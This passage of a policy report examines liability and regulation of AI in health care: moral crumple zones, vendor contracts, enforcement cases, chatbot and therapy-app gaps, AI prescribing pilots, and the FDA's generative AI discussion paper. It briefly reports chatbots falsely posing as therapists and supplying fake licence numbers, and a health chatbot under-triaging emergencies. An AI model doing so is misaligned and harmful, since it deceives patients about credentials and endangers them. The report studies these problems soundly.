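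The evidence is mixed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which a chatbot prepared patients' information for the doctor. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had this help from those of doctors who did not, and found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This suggests that doctors did not simply copy the chatbot. However, the researchers compared the notes as a whole, so the trial does not show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

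Nurses also can't check thoroughly every night for patients the ward model has missed. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients deteriorate, the alarm catches eight of them, and one alarm in seven is correct. There will be 56 alarms, and 12 of the 944 patients without an alarm will deteriorate. Nurses would have to examine about 79 patients without an alarm to find one of those 12. Hospitals buy such alarms partly to spare nurses this work.

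### Should the human in the loop take the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and its maker.

The idea soon reached health care. *In this month's Bulletin* (2020), the overview of the WHO journal's special issue on AI, lists a paper by Paul and Schaefer on moral crumple zones in national digital health programmes and one by Habli and colleagues on moral accountability. Control and understanding usually matter when we blame someone, and Habli and colleagues argue that clinicians have weaker control over an AI system's decisions and less understanding of how it reaches them. They want assessments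 of responsibility to include developers and safety engineers.

The main reply is that someone has to hold final authority. Software cannot see that a patient looks grey, and a developer in another city cannot decide at 2 a.m. whether to call a doctor. If responsibility were spread among everyone involved, each person might wait for another to act. The FSMB's position gives doctors a reason to think about a decision, because they know they will have to justify it.

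Some evidence also suggests that people do not automatically blame the clinician more when AI is involved. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked US adults to act as jurors in an imaginary case about a missed brain bleed. When the AI had found the bleed, 73% sided with the patient against the radiologist. When the AI had also missed it, 50% did, which was not clearly different from the result without AI. A clinician therefore looks much worse when the software gets it right, and may be slightly protected when it makes the same mistake. Real jurors might decide differently because they hear more evidence and discuss it with each other.

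A person can have final authority without bearing all of the blame or paying all of the compensation. The nurse should have the authority to call a doctor whatever the score, and deserves some criticism for ignoring the patient's confusion. But managers chose the threshold and the number of nurses on the shift, and the developer knew that the model worked less well for very old patients. If the patient had shown no symptoms, it would be unfair to blame the nurse for the missing alarm.

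### Contracts that move the cost

Contracts between developers and hospitals often determine who ultimately pays for harm. In *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause* (2009), Koppel and Kreda reported that contracts for hospital software left suppliers almost free of liability, even when their products contributed to harm. The suppliers reasoned that clinicians should be able to spot and correct the software's errors. The experiments on automation bias suggest that this reasoning is weak, at least for errors that are hard to notice.

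Suppose a court awards the missed patient $3 million against Group B, and the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's licence fee of $200,000. Group B or its insurer would pay at least $2.8 million, even if the model was mostly to blame. The contract does not prevent the patient from suing the developer, because he never signed it. The EU directive bans any contract term that limits a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, but it does not stop a hospital from agreeing to reimburse the developer.

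Before signing, Group B should ask for a higher limit, a promise that the developer will pay for harm from defects in the model, and access to the records it would need in court. A small hospital may not get these terms, for the same reason it may not get a model card.

### Enforcement against developers

Public authorities can also act against developers, usually over their advertising or their use of data. In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts clinical summaries. At least four major Texas hospitals used the software, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that a model makes up.

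The attorney general alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and misled hospitals, in breach of the state's consumer protection law. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its figures. According to Healthcare Dive, the company said the agreement was not a financial settlement. According to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, Pieces agreed to define the measures in its advertising and to tell hospital staff how far they should rely on its products. The agreement lasts five years, but Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the state could end it after one.

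Such a low error rate is very hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that it is below one in 100,000, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, but they count as evidence only if someone checked them. The requirement to define the measure is therefore useful, because a hospital can then ask who looked for errors and how. Although the case was against a developer, the attorney general also said that hospitals must train their staff and consider whether AI products are appropriate.

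Other cases have involved more serious allegations. In 2020 Practice Fusion, a US supplier of patient-record software, agreed to pay $145 million to resolve federal investigations, including one into payments from an opioid company in return for alerts that encouraged doctors to prescribe opioids. The alerts were ordinary decision support, not AI. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI to stop its chatbots from posing as licensed clinicians. Test chatbots had supplied fake Pennsylvania licence numbers on request, according to slides from the Brad Sherman Regulatory Conference's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026).

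None of these cases required a regulator to prove that a model's ordinary errors had injured a particular patient. Authorities can act more easily against false advertising or bribery than against an alarm whose maker discloses its poor results.

### Shared responsibility and compensation without fault

In its 2021 guidance, WHO recognises that when many people contribute to an AI system, it can end up that no one takes responsibility for its problems. It suggests a "faultless responsibility" model, in which everyone involved in developing and deploying the system shares responsibility for harm. It also raises the possibility of compensation funds that pay injured patients without requiring proof of fault. These are suggestions to governments, so a patient cannot claim anything under them.

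New Zealand already has a public scheme that covers many treatment injuries, including some caused by delayed treatment or failed equipment. Patients do not have to prove negligence, but they generally give up the right to sue for compensation. The EU directive also allows member states to set up schemes to compensate victims who cannot get damages from anyone liable, preferably without using public money.

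Critics usually object that a fund weakens the incentive to prevent harm, because the hospital and the developer no longer face a lawsuit. Governments could address this by making both pay into the fund and charging more to those whose systems cause more claims. Someone would still have to investigate each injury, because compensating patients would not by itself reveal that an alarm keeps missing people over 85.

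For the patient the model missed, a compensation fund would be better than a lawsuit. In court, he would have to prove what a different score at 2 a.m. would have changed, and he needs dialysis whether or not the model was legally defective.

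## Which AI applications do the frameworks leave unaddressed?

The ward model is fairly easy to regulate, because it has one purpose and shows one kind of output to trained staff. Much of the AI that patients now use answers any question they type, or runs on a model that the product's own developer does not control. Rules written for devices like the ward model can miss such software in four ways:

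- No rule: no law covers the matter.
- Silent rule: a general law applies but contains nothing specific about this use of AI.
- Future rule: legislators have adopted a specific rule, but it does not apply yet.
- Unenforced rule: a rule applies now, but the authority does not enforce it, either by stated policy or in practice.

The same product can fall into different gaps in different countries. The table gives the closest fit for each application.

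| Application | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbots asked for health advice | Silent rule: consumer law forbids false claims but sets no standard for medical answers | Silent rule: chatbots must identify themselves as AI, but the AI Act sets no standard for their medical answers |
| AI therapy apps | Unenforced rule: device law covers apps that claim to treat an illness | Future rule: high-risk duties from August 2028, in addition to device law |
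| Software that prescribes | Silent rule: prescribing laws assume a human prescriber | Future rule: the same high-risk duties |
| Insurers' coverage decisions | Silent rule in most states | Future rule: duties from December 2027 for public benefits and insurance prices |
| Products built on another company's model | No rule: the model's owner need not tell the product's developer about changes | Silent rule: the owner must document the model but need not announce changes in advance |

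### General chatbots

In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. ChatGPT Health lets users connect their medical records and fitness apps to the chatbot. Anthropic launched similar connections for Claude the same month. Patients come to appointments with a chatbot's interpretation of their laboratory results or a care plan it has written, according to Medical Economics.

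OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Device law starts from a product's intended purpose, so that statement does much to keep ChatGPT Health outside it. The US exclusion for decision support would not apply, because it covers only software for professionals. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are currently outside the FDA's purview. Generative features in other health products can also stay outside FDA review. In 2024 Dexcom added a generative feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to turn users' data into wellness recommendations, and said the feature needed no application.

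Chatbots do well in tests that leave out the user. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them what was wrong and what to do. When the researchers entered the descriptions directly, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and they were no better than a control group at choosing what kind of help to seek, such as a family doctor or an ambulance. Users often left out important details or did not pick the right answer from several suggestions.

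*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested the finished product on 60 cases written by clinicians. ChatGPT Health recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of all emergencies. In some cases, it told patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two.

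Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes. A better model can also ask better questions, but it still can't examine the user. No authority requires companies to repeat either test when they release a new version.

### AI therapy and companions

Nearly a quarter of people who use large language models have used one for mental health, according to a study in *JMIR Mental Health* that MedTech Dive cites. In November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. At the time, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, none of them for a mental health condition, according to Mondaq. It had authorised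 a few digital products for mental health, but most of these contained no AI and required a prescription.

An app that claims to treat depression is a device under US law. But the FDA's policy on low-risk apps covers software that helps people with diagnosed depression or anxiety maintain their coping skills, for example with a "skill of the day" or an audio message. The agency wrote that example for fixed content, which a reviewer could read in full. A developer might cite the example for a chatbot that composes new advice in every conversation. Other developers avoid the question of whether their product is a device by calling it a companion or a wellness coach.

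States have begun to fill this gap, in very different ways:

| State | Main requirement | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2025 | Only licensed professionals may offer therapy; they may use AI for support tasks, but AI may not make therapeutic decisions | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada, 2025 | Companies may not claim that their AI provides mental health care | Up to $15,000 per violation |
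| Utah, 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI and may not sell users' health information | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| New York, 2025 | Companions must respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and regularly remind users that they are not human | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California, 2026 | Companions need a published protocol for suicidal thoughts, with extra protection for children | Users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

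Illinois's law is the strictest for therapy, but it exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so a company can offer much the same conversation without calling it therapy. New York and California regulate what a chatbot does when a user is in danger, whatever the company calls the product. This seems a better way to protect people who confide in a general companion chatbot.

A ban could also stop products that work. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues assigned 210 adults to a chatbot called Therabot or to a waiting list. After four weeks, users with depression reported that their symptoms had fallen by about half on average, a larger improvement than in the waiting-list group. The researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, so the result is weak evidence about unmonitored apps.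 But it suggests that for many patients a chatbot should be compared with no treatment, because that is what a waiting list provides.

### Software that prescribes

Utah lets companies test AI under agreements that relax some state rules. In January 2026 it announced a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the software may not renew controlled drugs. A second pilot began on 5 October. Becker's Hospital Review reported that an AI from Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of skin treatments.

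Oversight of Nolla's system loosens in stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

If the physicians found no serious errors among the first 500 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about one in 170. That rate is probably acceptable for a short list of acne creams, though some are unsuitable in pregnancy. It would be too high for insulin or blood thinners, so a state that extends the pilot to riskier medicines should also lengthen the stages.

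Federal law largely leaves states to decide who may prescribe, and state laws are written for human prescribers whose licences can be revoked. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state permitted it and the FDA had authorised the product. Until such a law passes, Utah can waive its own requirements but not federal device law. If the FDA considers the software a device, the pilots are subject to a federal rule that is not being enforced, as well as prescribing laws that don't cover AI.

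### Insurers' decisions

An insurer's software can determine whether a patient gets treatment, even if it never gives medical advice. The US statute that excluded some decision support software from medical device law also excluded administrative software, including software that determines eligibility for health benefits, so the FDA does not review it.

In 2023 families sued the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, software that estimates how long patients need care after leaving hospital. They alleged a 90% error rate, based on insurers reversing about nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed. That figure does not measure the software's accuracy, since people mostly appeal decisions that look wrong. The families also said that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, which is more worrying if many of those who don't had a good case. UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage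 decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge allowed claims for breach of contract to go ahead.

Since January 2025, California has required a physician or other qualified professional, not an algorithm, to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. The federal agency that runs Medicare has told private insurers in the programme that they must consider each patient's circumstances and cannot deny care based on an algorithm alone. In June 2026, the American Medical Association adopted a policy that AI should assist with coverage decisions, not make them. Doctors have an interest in limiting denials, which take up their time and reduce their income, but patients largely share that interest.

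Requiring a doctor to sign each denial may not change much. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The program simply compared diagnoses with a list of tests, and a more capable AI would make it even easier to sign without reading. Regulators could learn more from how many denials each reviewer overturned and how many patients won on appeal than from signatures.

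The EU's list of high-risk uses includes public benefits and insurance prices, but not private insurers' decisions on individual claims.

### A model that another company controls

Suppose the ward model's developer adds an assistant that summarises nurses' notes and answers questions about the patient. The developer builds it on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, which it rents from another company over the internet. One night that company replaces the model with a new version. The next morning, although neither Group B nor the developer has changed anything, the assistant writes more fluent summaries but fails to mention confusion in elderly patients slightly more often.

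The FDA's change control plans cover changes that a developer intends to make, so they fit poorly when the change comes from the owner of a model the developer has built on. US law does not require the owner to warn the developer. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required owners of general-purpose models to give up-to-date documentation to companies that build on them, but the developer could receive it after the change.

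Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) advises developers to protect themselves by negotiating contracts that let them stay on a fixed version and give them advance notice of changes. Innolitics sells regulatory services to these developers, but the advice is sound. A start-up may have too little bargaining power to insist on these terms.

### The FDA's discussion paper

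On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It sets no policy, so it gives developers no requirements to follow. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, does not describe the evidence the agency expects in applications, and does not address whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

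The framework in the FDA's discussion paper would also apply only to products that are already devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not help developers determine whether a function is a device. Most questions that people ask general chatbots could therefore remain outside the framework even if the FDA adopted all of it.

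So far there are hardly any authorised generative AI devices for the guidance to cover. The US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised any. Innolitics counts one exception, an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics says a language model conducts the conversation while a fixed protocol makes the decisions. The two statements may differ only on whether a device counts as generative when its language model controls just the conversation.

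#### Independence and consequence

The FDA suggests judging each function on two axes. The first measures how independently the software acts, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on it:

- it gives information without directing anyone, such as a score for future heart disease
- it gives information that directs an action, such as a strong recommendation to seek emergency care
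- it takes action under a clinician's supervision
- it takes action by itself

The second axis measures how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to the usual risk management method for devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Independence represents probability, because an error is more likely to reach the patient when fewer people can stop it.

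Three products show how the grid works. The first two placements follow the FDA's own examples, and the third is an estimate.

| Product | Independence | Consequence of an error | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that explains a user's long-term risk of heart disease | Information, non-directive | Fairly limited, as there is time to correct it | Low |
| Chatbot that tells a user with chest pain whether to go to hospital | Information, directs an action | Severe | High |
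| Nolla's acne prescriber after the 500th patient | Acts by itself | Limited for most patients | Medium |

The chatbot that only talks ranks as higher risk than the software that prescribes, which seems right. The acne prescriber's position also changes over time. A physician supervises every action for the first 100 patients, so during that period the software belongs one step lower on the first axis, even though its code is the same. The FDA similarly compares two systems that act by themselves, and considers prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection less risky than ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

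A developer could not lower its product's position through careful wording alone. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make it less directive. A conversation can also begin with general information and end with instructions, so the FDA is considering how to assess risk over whole conversations.

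The FDA may treat software for patients as riskier than the same software for clinicians, because patients are less able to notice a mistake. It also asks whether a tool made for specialists is riskier when generalists use it, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

#### Testing a device like a doctor

Nobody can test an AI system on every question a patient might type, so the FDA models its approach on medical training, where examiners test a sample of a doctor's knowledge and senior colleagues then watch the doctor work. The FDA calls this a competency-based approach, and it has two stages before a product is sold.

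In the first stage, benchmarking, the developer tests the device on large sets of cases, away from patients. Innolitics lists ten elements that the FDA might include, covering safety, clinical skill, reliability across different patients and phrasings, and the ability to carry out multi-step tasks. For the chest pain chatbot, the developer would measure how often it missed an emergency and how often it sent people to hospital needlessly, since the FDA counts both as failures. The developer would also rephrase the questions, prolong the conversations and try to persuade the chatbot to exceed its limits.

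The second stage, clinical confirmation, can take five forms, in rising order of rigour:

1. The developer runs the device on questions from past patients.
2. The device works silently alongside real care, and nobody acts on its output.
3. Trained actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge how it handled real cases.
5. Researchers run a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial.

The developer would test the finished product as patients will use it, not just the foundation model. Where no single answer is correct, the developer could compare the product with a panel of clinicians or with an average clinician. Another language model could mark the answers if it was independent of both the developer and the foundation model's owner.

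The trial by Bean and colleagues strongly supports the second stage, because the models passed their part of the test but people still did badly when using them. It is also a reason for caution about trained actors, who are likely to describe symptoms more completely than a frightened person at home. The FDA acknowledges a further weakness of benchmarks, which is that a foundation model's training data may include public tests.

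Lenz thinks the two stages largely rename the verification and validation that developers already do. The paper also does not explain how a developer should decide what a device with open-ended outputs has to achieve. Lenz says this decision should come before any discussion of how to test the device.

#### Watching the device and the model underneath

Once a product is on sale, the FDA suggests repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and looking for declining performance. Repeating the benchmarks would suit the ward assistant well. Suppose the assistant must mention confusion in at least 94% of 1,000 test records that contain it, and does so in 950. After the model's owner changes the version, it does so in only 925. The developer would know within a day and could return to the old version if the owner still offered it.

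The FDA also proposes a voluntary "master file" for foundation models. The owner would give the agency confidential information about the model's design, training data, known failures and arrangements for announcing updates. A developer could then refer to the file in its application without seeing the contents. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that the FDA handles secret drug ingredients in a similar way. The FDA recognises that owners have little incentive to disclose anything. A file would help reviewers, but the developer would still need the owner to notify it directly of every change.

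The agency's most important question is whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this because studies before sale are expensive and test only one version of the device. Lenz notes that the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade, and that the monitoring might require new legal powers. Without those powers, the trade would be bad for patients, because developers could enter the market more easily straight away and dispute their duties later.

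### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA is already trying a version of this trade. In December 2025 it announced the Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) pilot, which accompanies a Medicare scheme that pays for better results in chronic illness. Participants can offer their devices without the usual authorisation while they collect data on patients' outcomes. The agency planned to choose up to about ten developers in each of four areas, including heart and metabolic disease and mental health.

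One of them is Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone, according to MedTech Dive. TEMPO is another use of enforcement discretion, so it adds to the rules that go unenforced. But Limbic's patients may still be better protected than people who confide in an ordinary companion app, because the FDA knows about the product and will see data on it. The data will be much more useful if Limbic compares its patients with similar people who did not use the service, since many people with depression improve without it.

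### What the comments said

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by mid-October, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes in principle but wants clear criteria and worked examples, so that two reviewers would place the same product in the same position. The Chamber fears that small differences in position could lead to large differences in cost, and that developers would then design around the boundaries. It also objects to the word "competency", which could suggest that a device has general human-like ability when it has only passed tests on particular tasks.

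The Chamber's other main objection is to treating software for patients as riskier by default. It argues that collecting points to raise at the next appointment is very different from recommending a dose change today. That is true, but the second axis already separates those two products. The FDA is concerned with cases where a cardiologist and a patient read otherwise identical outputs, and the patient is plainly less able to catch an error.

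Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health providers want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that the FDA should oversee chatbots and companions more closely whether or not companies market them for health.

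These positions were predictable from earlier consultations. After the FDA's first advisory meeting on generative AI in 2024, the device industry group AdvaMed said the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*). Hospitals do not want stricter rules everywhere. In a separate response, the American Hospital Association asked the FDA to make its lenient policy on single recommendations permanent.

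The health department says the comments will inform future guidance, which Covington warns could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in general in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years later. Narrower guidance may come sooner, because the FDA's plans for the current fiscal year include guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices.

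### WHO and the United Kingdom

WHO's 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models makes more demands than the FDA's paper. It recommends that governments assign a regulator to assess and approve these models for use in health care. Once a model has been released and is used on a large scale, independent parties should audit it and publish the results, broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability. Developers should involve patients and clinicians from the start and design models for well-defined tasks.

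The FDA and WHO differ most in whom they would scrutinize. The FDA would examine the finished device and invite the model's owner to volunteer information. WHO divides duties among all parties, from the company that trains the model to the hospital that uses it, so the model's owner in the ward assistant example would also have duties. WHO's approach fits that problem better. Its weakness is that "well-defined tasks" hardly describes the uses of a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people turn to for all kinds of purposes.

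The UK's MHRA uses intended purpose to decide whether software is a medical device. In a 2023 statement on large language models, it said that a general-purpose model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims, but that one adapted or directed to a medical purpose probably is. This leaves the same gap for general chatbots as US law. For products that do qualify, the MHRA set up the AI Airlock in 2024, where developers, the regulator and the NHS test ways for difficult AI products to meet the rules. Unlike TEMPO, the Airlock does not let companies sell a device without the usual approval, so it exposes fewer patients to untested products but produces less evidence of how they perform in everyday use.

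### Are the gaps a problem?

Some companies and business groups think new rules would do more harm than the gaps do. The Chamber warns that a badly designed framework could delay useful products and discourage investment. Many people who ask a chatbot about a rash at midnight have no doctor to ask, and most of those questions are harmless. General law already applies to these products. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test their companion chatbots and protect children. State attorneys general can act against false claims, and injured users can sue.

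General law, however, mostly applies after harm has occurred, and only if someone notices it. If a chatbot wrongly reassures someone, that person may die without anyone reading the conversation. Consumer law also mainly covers what a company promises, so it can be hard to apply to a developer that promises nothing. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that chatbots are among the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health, and that suppliers do not always keep their products working well.

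Gaps can also hold back useful tools. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that many are focusing on administrative software until the FDA explains what it wants, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". If that is typical, unclear rules are diverting investment from the products that could help patients most.

Whether new duties are justified therefore depends on the application. Requiring approval for every new version of a general chatbot would be impractical, since companies release them every few months. But the largest companies could run a standard test of how each version handles emergencies and publish the results at little cost, so users could see which chatbots miss emergencies. For an app that claims to treat depression, the FDA only needs to enforce existing law or admit the developer to a programme like TEMPO. The cheapest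 gap to close is the one for which the table lists no rule. It could be closed by requiring owners of foundation models to give medical developers 30 days' notice of a change and to keep the old version running in the meantime.
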